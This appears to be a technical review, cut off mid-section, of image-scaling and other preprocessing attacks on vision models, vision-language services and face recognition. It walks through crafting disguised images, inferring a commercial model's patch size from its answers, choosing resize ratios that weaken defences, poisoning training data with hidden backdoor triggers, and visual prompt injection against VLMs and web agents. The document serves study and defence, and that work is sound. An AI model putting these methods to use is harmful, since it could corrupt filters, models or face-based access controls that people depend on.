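# Attacks on image preprocessing in machine vision and biometric systems: feasibility, consequences and defences

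## How images reach a vision model, and what an attacker needs

A vision model is a program that has learned from many examples to turn an image into a label, a description, a location or a match. When a person uploads an image file, other software first decodes it, rotates and crops the picture, shrinks it and converts it to numbers, and the model receives only the numbers. Engineers call these steps preprocessing.

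Attacks on preprocessing exploit the difference between the image file and the pixel values the model receives. Researchers have given most attention to the image-scaling attack, in which an image appears to show something different after software shrinks it. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a 672 × 224 pixel picture of a sheep that the machine-learning framework Caffe resized to a 224 × 224 picture of a wolf. The classifier labelled it "White Wolf", which was correct for the image it received. The commercial image service of the Chinese company Baidu labelled a similar sheep picture "Grey Wolf", with a confidence score of 0.94.

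### From file to model input

A photograph sent to ResNet-50, an image classifier that developers have reused widely since 2015, might measure 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. A decoder expands the compressed JPEG or PNG file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255.

Many phones store a picture as the sensor recorded it and add an EXIF orientation tag to the file's metadata to record which way is up. By default, *torchvision.io.decode_image*, a function in the popular machine-learning library PyTorch, ignores this tag, while a decoder from NVIDIA applies it. The same file can therefore reach one model upright and another on its side.

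Programs also differ in how they handle transparency. A PNG file may carry a fourth value for each pixel, the alpha value, which sets how opaque the pixel is, but most models accept only three. OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* describes an "unchanged" mode that keeps the alpha values; the other modes drop them. The "unchanged" mode also ignores the orientation tag, so a developer who uses it to keep the alpha values loses automatic rotation. Software can instead place the picture on a solid background. An older version of MMCV, a library for vision research, uses a brownish grey because, according to a comment in the code, the default conversion of transparent greyscale images puts them on black, which can hide black objects. A person who opens the same file on a white page may see a different picture from the one the model receives.

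PyTorch's *resnet50* lists the remaining steps for ResNet-50. Software resizes the image so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, using bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. The photograph is now 455 × 256. The software then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels and discards the other 57% of the resized picture, mostly at the left and right. Finally, it normalises each value by dividing it by 255, subtracting a fixed average for that colour and dividing the result by a fixed spread. A red value of 200 becomes (200/255 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 1.31. These steps reduce the roughly 25 million values in the decoded photograph to 150,528.

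Developers have to preprocess images in use the same way they did in training. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026) describes identical preprocessing in both phases as "a critical design decision" and sends every image through one shared function. This function pads the image with black to a square before resizing, so it crops nothing. According to PyTorch's documentation, there is no standard way to preprocess images for pre-trained models. Even PyTorch's two sets of weights for ResNet-50 differ, since the newer set requires a shorter side of 232 pixels instead of 256. An attacker benefits from preprocessing that stays fixed for as long as a model is in service, but an image crafted for one model may fail against the next.

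In a car, image processing starts before any file exists. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) traces the signal from the lens and sensor to an image signal processor, which reconstructs full colour from single-colour measurements, corrects tone and removes noise. The processor may also scale, crop and compress the image. Much of this processing is specific to the manufacturer, so it is harder for an outsider to reproduce than a function in a public library.

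### Why systems still resize

The older reason for resizing is that many image classifiers have an input layer of fixed size. Xiao and colleagues found fixed sizes in all nine popular models they examined, from 32 × 32 pixels for LeNet-5 to 299 × 299 for Inception V3 and V4. Images may need resizing even when the camera is fixed. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving took images of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras it recommended produced between 320 × 240 and 1928 × 1208. Developers who did not want to retrain the models had to resize the images, and the sample programs that Xiao and colleagues inspected did so without an explicit instruction from the programmer.

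Newer models that combine vision and language accept many image sizes, and the reason for resizing is mostly cost. These models divide an image into square patches, and providers bill for each patch as one or more tokens. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a patch size of 28 × 28 pixels for Claude models. The example photograph would need 10,764 tokens at full size, so Anthropic's service shrinks it to fit a limit of 4,784 tokens on recent models and 1,568 on older ones. OpenAI lets the customer choose a level of detail, and its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by default keeps the original dimensions of any image up to 65,535 pixels a side.

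The table shows how several systems process the same photograph. The scaling ratio, calculated here from the documented rules, is the side length of the original divided by that of the resized image.

| System and setting | Size after resizing | Scaling ratio | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 455 × 256, then a 224 × 224 crop | 8.4 | PyTorch |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 7.5 | OpenAI |
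| GPT-4o, high detail | 1365 × 768 | 2.8 | OpenAI |
| Claude, standard tier | 1456 × 819 | 2.6 | Anthropic |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2576 × 1449 | 1.5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | unchanged | 1.0 | OpenAI |

A high ratio helps the attacker, because a resizer that keeps few pixels may discard most of what a person sees. At their default settings, the newest services have therefore removed much of this opportunity for ordinary photographs, but a customer who selects low detail to save money restores it. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a developer can also have the service reject an oversized image with an error instead of resizing it, although padding, format conversion and orientation correction still take place.

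### From a face to a decision

Face recognition adds several stages. A camera captures an image, or a user uploads one. A detector finds the face and marks points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates and crops the image so that these points land in standard positions, and resizes it to the recognition model's input size. The model converts the face to a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Two images of the same person should produce similar templates.

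The system compares templates, not pictures. A common score for two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*)/(‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), and the system declares a match when the score reaches a threshold its operator chose. A separate liveness check, which may run before or alongside the comparison, is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera.

At enrolment, the system stores a person's template for later use. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares the new template with the one on file for that identity, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many identification, nobody claims an identity and the system searches all enrolled templates for the best match. A false match occurs when the templates of two different people score above the threshold. This risk grows with the number of people searched. If each comparison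 has a probability *f* of a false match and the comparisons are independent, a search through *N* people produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million, the probability is about 1% for 10,000 people and 63% for a million.

Resizing happens here too, often more than once. *MADPromptS* (2025) tests a detector for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces so that either person can pass as the holder of one document. The software crops each face, resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels and normalises it before the detector receives it. A recognition model in the same system may need a different size, and an image crafted for one resizer may not work on the other. The attacker also has to predict where alignment will place the eyes, as well as the final size.

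### What an attacker needs

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can access and must avoid. Success rates mean little without one. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras and report that the papers' varied threat models and assumptions make the risks they describe hard to compare.

The difficulty of the attack depends on the attacker's goal. Xiao and colleagues name four images. The source image is what the file should look like to people, and the target image is what the attacker wants the model to receive. The attack image is the crafted file, and the output image is what the resizer produces from that file. In the strong form, the attacker fixes both source and target, for instance a particular sheep and a particular wolf. The weak form is easier because the attacker fixes only the target and leaves the file's appearance fairly free.

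The attacker needs to know the size of the resized image and the interpolation method, but not the model's internal values. The size and method are often easy to guess, because most systems use one of a few public libraries, each with a few methods. Some providers now publish part of this information. Anthropic, for example, supplies code that computes the exact dimensions after resizing, though the code does not identify the interpolation method its servers use.

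If the provider doesn't publish the patch size, an attacker may be able to infer it from the model's answers. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only send images and questions to a commercial model and read its text answers. They sent grids of coloured squares and asked how many squares lay along each side. When the resized squares measured an exact multiple of the model's patch size, the borders between them fell between patches and accuracy dropped. For Claude 3.7, the drops came at multiples of 14 pixels, which suggests a patch size of 14 pixels.

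GPT-4o showed no such pattern at first, which suggested that the service resized every image to one fixed size. The researchers therefore placed the grid on a larger blank canvas of side *L*. If the service shrinks the canvas to side *S* and uses patches of side *P*, the drops should recur every *PL*/*S* pixels. On a canvas of 448 pixels they recurred every 14, so *S*/*P* had to be 32. To find *S*, the researchers resized test images to several candidate sizes before submitting them and counted how often the answers matched those for the original images. Agreement was clearly highest at 512, which gives a patch size of 16. A basic run costs about $10 to $50. The method assumes that the service does not crop images, and it can fail where resizing varies with content or at random. It also does not identify the interpolation method.

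Access means the point at which the attacker can place an image. An attacker can control every pixel in a file submitted through a public upload form, contributed to a training set, or emailed to an office that accepts photographs for enrolment that way. Someone standing in front of a working camera does not have this control, because the lens, sensor and compression all alter the pixel values.

Disguising an image helps an attacker only if a moderator, a data labeller, a passport clerk or a second piece of software examines the full-size file and could stop it. If no person or other software checks the upload, an attacker who wants the model to receive a picture of a wolf can send one undisguised.

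These conditions affect the three harms of most practical concern differently. The first is a wrong decision in use, such as a content filter passing an image it should block. The second is data poisoning, in which tampered training images damage or steer the model. The loss from poisoning may be largely working time, a third harm that can be called denial of engineering effort. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) expect significant damage to productivity when developers search for the fault in a poorly performing model without knowing that someone has altered the training images.

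The third is unauthorised access through face recognition. TechTalks' *Image-scaling attacks highlight dangers of adversarial machine learning* gives the example of an employee who slips pictures with an outsider's hidden face into the training data for a company's entry system. Engineers who test the system on authorised staff and a few strangers would not notice the attack. The example assumes that the company trains a model on its own employees' faces. If a system instead uses a ready-made model and stored templates, the weak point is the enrolment photograph.

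Preprocessing attacks are easy to confuse with three other kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a particular model produce a wrong output. An image-scaling attack doesn't depend on a model error and can work against any model that receives images from the same resizer. A presentation attack shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask. An injection attack replaces the camera's signal with a digital image or video, and has separate test standards. An attacker who can do this may not need a disguised image. Preprocessing attacks can also be combined with other methods. When Hu and colleagues designed adversarial examples around GPT-4o's resizing, their success rate on 1,000 images rose from 78.5% to 86.5%, a modest gain over a method that already worked without knowledge of the resizing.

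Several kinds of evidence bear on how serious these attacks are. Theory can show when an attack is possible, and laboratory tests can show that it works under stated conditions, but *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) notes that many such settings can be criticised as artificial and that little work covers real-world practice. A survey of developers can measure whether people notice tampered images in an exercise, but the conditions differ from those of normal work. Tests on live services show that a real system was vulnerable on a given date. Only incident records can show that attackers have used a method, and a lack of records is weak evidence that they haven't when the attack is designed to go unnoticed.

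## What signal theory says about resizing attacks

Resizing is arithmetic, so theory can show which pixels an attacker has to change and by how much. Theory is less useful for predicting whether a person will notice the changes. A successful attack image has to match the target after resizing (the output condition) and still look like the source at full size (the concealment condition).

### The attack as an optimisation problem

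Xiao and colleagues combined the two conditions in one problem. Call the source image *S*, the target *T*, the attack image *A* and the output *D*. *S* and *A* have *m* rows and *n* columns of pixels, while the smaller *T* and *D* have *m′* rows and *n′* columns. The attacker adds a set of changes Δ to the source, so that *A* = *S* + Δ, and looks for the Δ that

minimises ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε,

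with every pixel of *A* between 0 and 255.

The term ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. It is only a rough measure of how visible the attack is, because a dark dot adds the same amount in gravel, where it is hard to see, as in a clear sky, where it is obvious. The term ‖…‖∞ is the largest difference at any single pixel, so no output pixel may differ from the target by more than ε. Xiao and colleagues set ε at 1% of the maximum pixel value, or about 2.5 grey levels.

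Popular libraries shrink an image first horizontally and then vertically, which allows a compact formula for the resizer:

*D* = *L* · *A* · *R*

Each column of *R* lists how much each old pixel in a row contributes to one new pixel. Each row of *L* does the same for the vertical direction. The weights for a new pixel add up to one, so a uniformly grey picture keeps its shade. For example, when the Pillow library shrinks a row of four pixels to two with bilinear interpolation, the first new pixel takes 3/7 of the first old pixel, 3/7 of the second, 1/7 of the third and nothing from the fourth. *L* and *R* depend only on the image sizes before and after resizing and the interpolation method, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them for any picture with the same settings.

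The formula makes the strong form of the attack a convex quadratic programme, for which standard software can find the best solution if one exists. A single calculation for a 1600 × 1600 image would involve 2.56 million unknowns per colour channel. Xiao and colleagues instead reverse the order of the resizer, working out the vertical changes column by column and then the horizontal changes row by row. For an image that shrinks to 224 × 224, this gives 1,824 separate problems with 1,600 unknowns each, with a slight loss of precision. The weak form fixes only the target and maximises the difference between the attack image and an enlarged copy of the target. This is not a convex problem, so it is harder to solve to the optimum, although the attacker has more freedom.

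Some pairs of source and target images have no good solution. Hiding a black target in a white source requires the largest possible change at every pixel that affects the resized image, and Xiao and colleagues note that people would see the dark dots even if the software found a solution.

Other processing steps complicate the calculation. If a service shrinks an image twice, the attacker must multiply the matrices for both steps. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) shows that halving an image twice with common methods generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step, so an attack image made for the single step may fail. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows every step can often compensate, but only where a reverse transformation exists.

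### A row of eight pixels

A small example shows how the choice of resizer changes the attack. Software shrinks a row of eight light grey pixels, each with the value 200, to two pixels. The attacker wants the output to be 80, 200, a dark pixel followed by a light one. Because the image has only one row, *L* is not needed, and *R* has eight rows and two columns.

Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one. If it copies the first and the fifth, *R* contains a 1 in those two places and zeros elsewhere. The attacker sets the first pixel to 80 and leaves the other seven unchanged.

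Bilinear resizing averages the pixels around a chosen position. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the positions that several libraries use. In this example, OpenCV's rule places the first position halfway between the second and third pixels, so an attacker has to change both. Area averaging gives equal weight to all four pixels in each half of the row. Pillow's bilinear resizing uses a wider window, which reaches into the other half.

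For each case, the table gives the attack row with the smallest sum of squared changes. The values were calculated for this report, for an exact match (ε = 0), and rounded to whole grey levels.

| Resizer | Attack row | Pixels changed | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 80, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 1 | 14,400 |
| Bilinear, OpenCV | 200, 80, 80, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 2 | 28,800 |
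| Area averaging | 80, 80, 80, 80, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 4 | 57,600 |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 85, 39, 45, 104, 163, 222, 245, 232 | 8 | about 77,500 |

All four rows meet the output condition, but under area averaging the attack row is the target enlarged, so anyone who looks at the file will see the target. Pillow's windows overlap, so darkening the left half of the row also darkens the second output pixel, and the attacker has to brighten the right end to compensate.

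### Undersampling as the root cause

Shocher divides ordinary resizing into four steps. Software finds where each new pixel falls on the old grid, collects the old pixels around that point, weights each one by a function of its distance, and adds up the weighted values. The weighting function is the kernel, and its width, σ, is the number of old pixels it covers in one direction. The kernels for adjacent new pixels are centred β old pixels apart, where β is the scaling ratio, so there are gaps between them when σ is less than β.

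Quiring and colleagues identify this combination of sparse sampling and a narrow kernel as the root cause of image-scaling attacks. According to the sampling theorem, samples taken every β pixels can represent only patterns that repeat every 2β pixels or more. Finer patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows a photograph of a brick wall breaking up into speckle when software keeps only every *k*-th pixel. Blurring the photograph before sampling removes the fine pattern and keeps the wall recognisable.

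Aliasing happens by accident in the brick wall example, but an attacker can cause it deliberately by placing a fine pattern exactly where the resizer takes its samples. If every fourth pixel of a light row is dark and the resizer copies only those pixels, the output is solid black or grey, even though three quarters of the original row is light. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as "targeted aliasing".

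The same regularity leaves a trace in the image's frequency spectrum, which breaks the image down into repeating patterns of different fineness. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) derives where this trace should appear. For a reduction to 224 × 224, peaks should occur around every 224th position in each direction. With bilinear or bicubic resizing, the attacker must change more pixels, but the changes still follow a grid. When the scaling ratio is not a whole number, the grid spacing alternates between two values, which adds another periodic signal.

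### How many pixels the resizer reads

A simple count shows how much of the picture an attacker can leave untouched. Each new pixel draws on at most σₕ × σᵥ old ones, where the subscripts mark the horizontal and vertical directions. For every new pixel there are βₕ × βᵥ old pixels in the image. The share *r* of the original that the resizer reads therefore satisfies

*r* ≤ (σₕσᵥ)/(βₕβᵥ).

Resizing a 1600 × 1600 image to 224 × 224 shrinks it by a factor of about 7.14 in each direction, so there are about 51 source pixels for each output pixel. Nearest-neighbour resizing reads only one of them. A 640 × 480 camera frame resized to the same dimensions shrinks by factors of only 2.86 and 2.14, which leaves about six source pixels for each output pixel.

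| Method | Kernel width | Share read, 1600 × 1600 | Share read, 640 × 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 2% | 16% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 8% | 65% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 31% | 100% |
| Area averaging | β | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand side of the formula exceeds one for bicubic resizing of the camera frame, because neighbouring windows overlap and the resizer reads some pixels more than once. Even bilinear resizing reads most of this frame, which leaves an attacker little room to preserve the source image. An attacker who controls the file, unlike one facing a fixed camera, can enlarge the picture before crafting the attack. The unread share then rises quickly, because the number of old pixels per new one grows with the square of the resizing ratio.

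The value of *r* below which an attack becomes invisible varies between pairs of images. In one example, Quiring and colleagues hid a cat in another picture at a ratio of 4. The cat was invisible with a kernel width of 1, when the resizer read about 6% of the pixels, and visible with a width of 2, when it read 25%. The bound treats all pixels within a window alike, although bicubic resizing gives most of the weight to those near the centre, so it can overstate how many pixels an attacker has to change substantially. In a user study by Quiring and colleagues, participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at ratios above 5.

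At some ratios, a resizer reads far fewer pixels than its kernel covers. The standard bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels give zero weight to pixels that lie one or more whole pixels from their centre. If the centre falls exactly on a pixel of the original image, only that pixel counts, and the method behaves like nearest-neighbour resizing. Quiring and colleagues found this in OpenCV at odd whole-number ratios and in TensorFlow at all whole-number ratios. An attacker could therefore crop the 1600 × 1600 image to 1568 × 1568, which gives a ratio of exactly 7. OpenCV's bilinear method would then read about 2% of the pixels instead of 8%.

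### Kernel widths in common libraries

Two libraries can use the same name for a method and still differ in how easy they are to attack. Quiring and colleagues inspected the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow's image module 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 and found the following kernel widths.

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
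| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

Pillow widened its kernel in proportion to the reduction for every method except nearest-neighbour. When an image was reduced by a factor of 7.14, Pillow's bilinear kernel covered about 14 pixels in each direction, compared with two in OpenCV and TensorFlow. Shocher describes this widening as the common way to prevent aliasing.

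Bilinear resizing was the default in Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow. It was vulnerable in Caffe, which relied on OpenCV, but much more robust in PyTorch, which relied on Pillow. Programmers who called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour resizing by default instead.

These widths and defaults apply to the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected, so a developer should check the version in use. One way is to use a technique that Xiao and colleagues devised for attackers. The developer creates a square image with white pixels along the diagonal and black pixels elsewhere, shrinks only its height, and divides the resulting values by 255. Each row of the result approximates a row of *L*, and the number of non-zero entries in it shows how many old pixels the resizer reads. Negative weights disappear on a black background, so bicubic and Lanczos resizing need a mid-grey background with slightly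 brighter pixels on the diagonal. Repeating the check at several ratios, including whole numbers, is worthwhile.

### What a safe resizer needs

A safe resizer must read every pixel, which requires a kernel at least as wide as the scaling ratio (σ ≥ β). That width is not enough if the kernel gives most pixels almost no weight. OpenCV's Lanczos kernel had a fixed width of 8, which is wide enough for a scaling ratio of 7.14, but its weight is concentrated near the centre. Quiring and colleagues left Lanczos out of their main tests because its results resembled those for bicubic resizing.

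Suppose an attacker wants to change one output pixel by δ, and the original pixels contribute to it with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. If no other output pixel or limit on pixel values interferes, the smallest possible sum of squared changes to the original pixels is δ²/(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …). This equals δ² when one pixel has all the weight, and *N*δ² when *N* pixels share it equally, which is the highest value for a window of *N* pixels with weights that add up to one. At a ratio of 7.14, area averaging therefore makes this sum about 51 times as large as nearest-neighbour resizing does.

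With many resizers, an attacker cannot hide the change by spreading it thinly across the image. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of faint patterns that owners add to their photographs to disrupt AI image editors, proves that if a kernel has no negative weights, resizing cannot increase the largest change to any pixel. Each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so it cannot change by more than the most heavily changed of them. In the row of eight pixels, the first output pixel had to fall by 120 grey levels, so at least one original pixel had to change by 120 or more.

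An image-scaling attack therefore depends on large changes to few pixels. If each pixel in the file can change by at most 4 grey levels, each pixel in the resized image can also change by at most 4. Changes that small might still work as an adversarial example, but they cannot make a picture of a sheep show a wolf after resizing.

Area averaging also prevents the attacker from leaving most pixels unchanged. Lowering a block's average brightness from 200 to 80, for example, means changing 60% of its pixels, even if the attacker turns them completely black. The attacker can change less by choosing a source image closer in brightness to the target, but this limits the choice of disguise.

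Bicubic and Lanczos kernels have negative weights, so the result of Guo and colleagues does not apply to them. With a common bicubic kernel, the weights for a new pixel midway between old ones in a row are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If an attacker darkens the two inner pixels and brightens the two outer ones, all four changes darken the output. Changing each pixel by 96 grey levels moves the output by 120, provided the outer pixels are dark enough to brighten by that much. In two dimensions, the necessary change falls to about 77. The negative weights therefore help the attacker somewhat, but the changes remain large.

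Safe resizing has drawbacks. Reading every pixel takes longer, which can matter in real-time systems, and uniform weights can blur details that a model needs. Some of the attacker's changes also remain in the average, so the output may be a slightly damaged version of the source.

Even a safe resizer can remove details that a person can see. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) describes visible changes that resizing removes completely. With area averaging, an attacker can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour by the same amount without changing the average. With bicubic resizing to half size, changes in the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1 across four adjacent columns cancel out. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such patterns to make pairs of images that had different correct answers but were identical after preprocessing, for example one image with three marks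 and one with two. They succeeded in all 45 attempts across three models, and none of 147 control pairs became identical.

Cakiroglu and colleagues screened 20 bicubic configurations and found that the method worked only at whole-number ratios, and that only eight of 200 benchmark images could carry a clearly legible mark. Unlike the sheep and wolf attack, the method removes content from the image the model receives without adding any. A content filter with a safe resizer could still miss a mark that people can see.

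Theory about pixel values also does not determine what people and models recognise at different sizes. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) reports on images whose hidden content models described only after the images were reduced with a Lanczos filter from 512 to 64 pixels a side. A wide kernel may therefore not rule out every image whose apparent content changes with its size, although the test compared models' answers and did not measure what people saw.

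### When concealment is worth something

Without the concealment condition, an attacker could simply overwrite the source with the target, as Quiring and colleagues point out. They dismiss this option because it would be easy to detect, but that holds only if a person or other software examines the full-size image and can act on what it shows.

Disguise also has a price, because an undisguised picture of a wolf remains a wolf under almost any resizer while a disguised one depends on the right size and method. Let *s* be the probability that the disguised file produces the target, and *p* the probability that someone checks the full-size image. A checker stops an undisguised target with probability *u* and a disguised one with probability *d*. If checking and resizing are independent, the undisguised file succeeds with probability 1 − *pu* and the disguised file with probability *s*(1 − *pd*).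 Disguise pays when

*s*(1 − *pd*) > 1 − *pu*.

If nobody checks, *p* is zero and the condition becomes *s* > 1, which is impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that the disguise works on the resizer 90% of the time, and that a checker stops 95% of undisguised targets and 10% of disguised ones. The attacker then gains from disguise once the chance of a check exceeds about 12%.

An ordinary user or another program can act as the checker. A data labeller who sees a wolf labelled "sheep" will probably correct the label. Someone who passes a stranger's picture to an AI assistant may hesitate if they can see instructions to the assistant in it. A second program that reads the image at another size may also reject it, in which case the attacker needs a file that both programs accept.

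An attacker who wants continued access also has a reason to disguise an image if the operator keeps uploaded files and might investigate later.

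## Laboratory attacks through resizing, in use and in training

Researchers ran the main laboratory tests of resizing attacks in 2019 and 2020, both on classifiers in use and on training data. The age of the classifiers matters little because the attack does not depend on a model error. Changes in resizing software and the size at which services now process images matter more.

### One sheep in three frameworks

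Xiao and colleagues first tested the attack with full knowledge of the input size and the interpolation method. They wrote one small classification program each for Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch (the predecessor of PyTorch). Each program ran GoogleNet, which takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, on the 672 × 224 sheep picture with the hidden wolf. An attempt counted as a success if the file met the mathematical constraints and the program gave the wrong label. The attack succeeded against the default resizing method of all three frameworks, and against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in general. They did not verify it for area averaging or Lanczos resizing, and they warned that a method would not be proven safe if their software failed to attack it.

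A single pair of images can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. The dimensions also favoured the attacker, because the picture shrank by a factor of exactly 3 in width and kept its height. Quiring and colleagues later found that at that ratio, bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow behave like nearest-neighbour resizing. The programs therefore probably read only one column of pixels in three. At a ratio of 2.9, bilinear resizing would have read about two columns in three, and the attack would have left much less of the sheep unaltered.

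### Success rates for 600 pairs of images

Quiring and colleagues measured the attack on a larger scale. They drew 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target image of a different class. The classifier was VGG19, which also takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. There were 120 source images in each of five bands of scaling ratio: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10. If the ratios for width and height differed, the smaller one determined the band.

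Their attack software started with a tolerance ε of 1 grey level. When it found no solution, it raised the tolerance step by step to as much as 50, far above the 2.5 or so that Xiao and colleagues allowed. To check the output condition, the researchers looked for a match between VGG19's five most likely labels for the resized attack image and its five for the target. This test is fairly lenient, but it suits an attacker who cares about the label rather than an exact copy of the target.

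The attack met the output condition in almost every case for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. The exception was Pillow's bilinear method, where it succeeded in 87% of cases because the attack software found no solution for some image pairs.

These tests used random pairs and did not exploit whole-number ratios, so a careful attacker could disguise the target better.

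### What people noticed

To test the concealment condition, Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people with different professional backgrounds. Each participant saw three images from each band of scaling ratios. For each image, participants chose one or more of three classes: the source class, the hidden target's class and an unrelated class. The attack counted as concealed only if the participant chose the source class alone.

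Participants missed most attacks with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but they noticed the target every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

| Resizer, in the versions of 2020 | Output condition | Concealment condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV and TensorFlow: nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic | met in almost all cases | most attacks unnoticed above a ratio of 5 |
| Pillow: bilinear | met in 87% of cases | every attack noticed |
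| Pillow: bicubic | met in almost all cases | every attack noticed |

A disguised attack must meet both conditions in the same file, so its success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two conditions' rates. In this study, that lower rate was zero for Pillow's bicubic method, although the method would have looked as vulnerable as OpenCV's if judged by the output condition alone.

The study may understate how often data labellers would be deceived, because its list of classes gave participants a hint that labellers would usually lack, that an image might contain a second subject. It may also overstate this, because it tested whether people recognised the target, not whether they noticed something odd. A participant who saw unexplained speckle but no second subject still counted as deceived, whereas a suspicious labeller might have set the file aside.

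The researchers also calculated the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of how closely two images match. It can be written as

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/*e*),

where *e* is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of the source and those of the attack image. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher values mean a closer match. Quiring and colleagues regarded values above 25 dB as a strong match and values below 15 dB as a failed attack. These thresholds correspond to differences of about 14 and 45 grey levels.

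A nearest-neighbour resizer reads a smaller share of an image's pixels as the scaling ratio rises, so an attacker has to alter less of the image. Suppose the attacker changes each of the pixels it reads by 100 grey levels. At a ratio of 3, this affects one pixel in nine and gives a PSNR of about 18 dB. At a ratio of 7.14, it affects one pixel in 51 and gives about 25 dB. In the tests on OpenCV and TensorFlow, PSNR also rose with the ratio and passed 25 dB.

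In a 2023 follow-up, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck applied both conditions from the start, creating 1,000 random pairs from ImageNet and keeping only the attack images that met both. The number that passed varied with the library and the method, so they used 585, the largest number available for every combination. About four in ten pairs therefore seem to have failed in the least favourable combination, even though the study left out Pillow's robust methods.

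Concealment also depends on how a person views the file. Xiao and colleagues displayed their sheep picture at 224 × 224 pixels in several web browsers of the time and found that the browser's resizing could change what the picture showed. A labeller who works from thumbnails might therefore see the target and reject the file.

### What disturbs the attack

In a working system, other processing steps often come before resizing. Xiao and colleagues list the ones that can interfere with the attack, but they did not measure how often each defeats it. The last column of the table is inferred, for each disturbance, from their argument about reversing known steps and from the arithmetic of resizing.

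| Disturbance | Effect on an unprepared attack | What knowledge of the pipeline allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping before resizing | The resizer samples the wrong pixels, or the crop removes them | Crafting the attack for the part that remains, if the crop is always the same |
| Blurring or sharpening | Nearest-neighbour output may survive in filtered form; bilinear and bicubic output usually does not | Including the filter in the calculation, but a blur forces changes to more pixels |
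| Rotation by an arbitrary angle | The attack pattern no longer fits the sampling grid | Rotating the file in advance, with some loss |
| Mirroring or a half-turn | Often none | An exact reverse |
| Colour conversion | Similar to filtering | Choosing colours that convert to the right values |
| Similar sizes before and after resizing | Too few unread pixels to preserve the source | Enlarging the source first, if the system accepts the larger file |
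| White source, black target | Visible dark dots, or no solution | Choosing a different pair of images |

ResNet-50's central crop comes after resizing, so the attacker only has to place the target in the middle of the resized picture. A crop before resizing is a greater obstacle because it changes the scaling ratio and the position of every sampled pixel. Xiao and colleagues expect an attack that was not designed for such a crop to survive it only in special cases, such as when the crop preserves the image's proportions and the resizer uses the nearest-neighbour method.

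An attacker who knows the exact blur filter can treat the filter and the resizer as a single operation and solve the same kind of optimisation problem as before. But blurring before resizing has the same effect as using a wider kernel, so even this attacker must change more of the image, which makes the target harder to hide.

A phone's orientation tag is a minor obstacle to the attack, because the attacker supplies the file and can leave the tag out.

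Knowing the pipeline helps an attacker little when one of its steps is random. Developers often crop training images at random to give the model more varied examples. If the random crop comes before resizing, the attacker cannot know which pixels the resizer will read. An attack that works reliably on a classifier in use may therefore often fail when training software loads the same file.

### Hidden backdoor triggers

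Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether resizing could hide tampering with training data. Their first experiment concerned backdoors. In an established backdoor method called BadNets, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The model learns to assign that class to almost any image with the trigger, while classifying other images normally.

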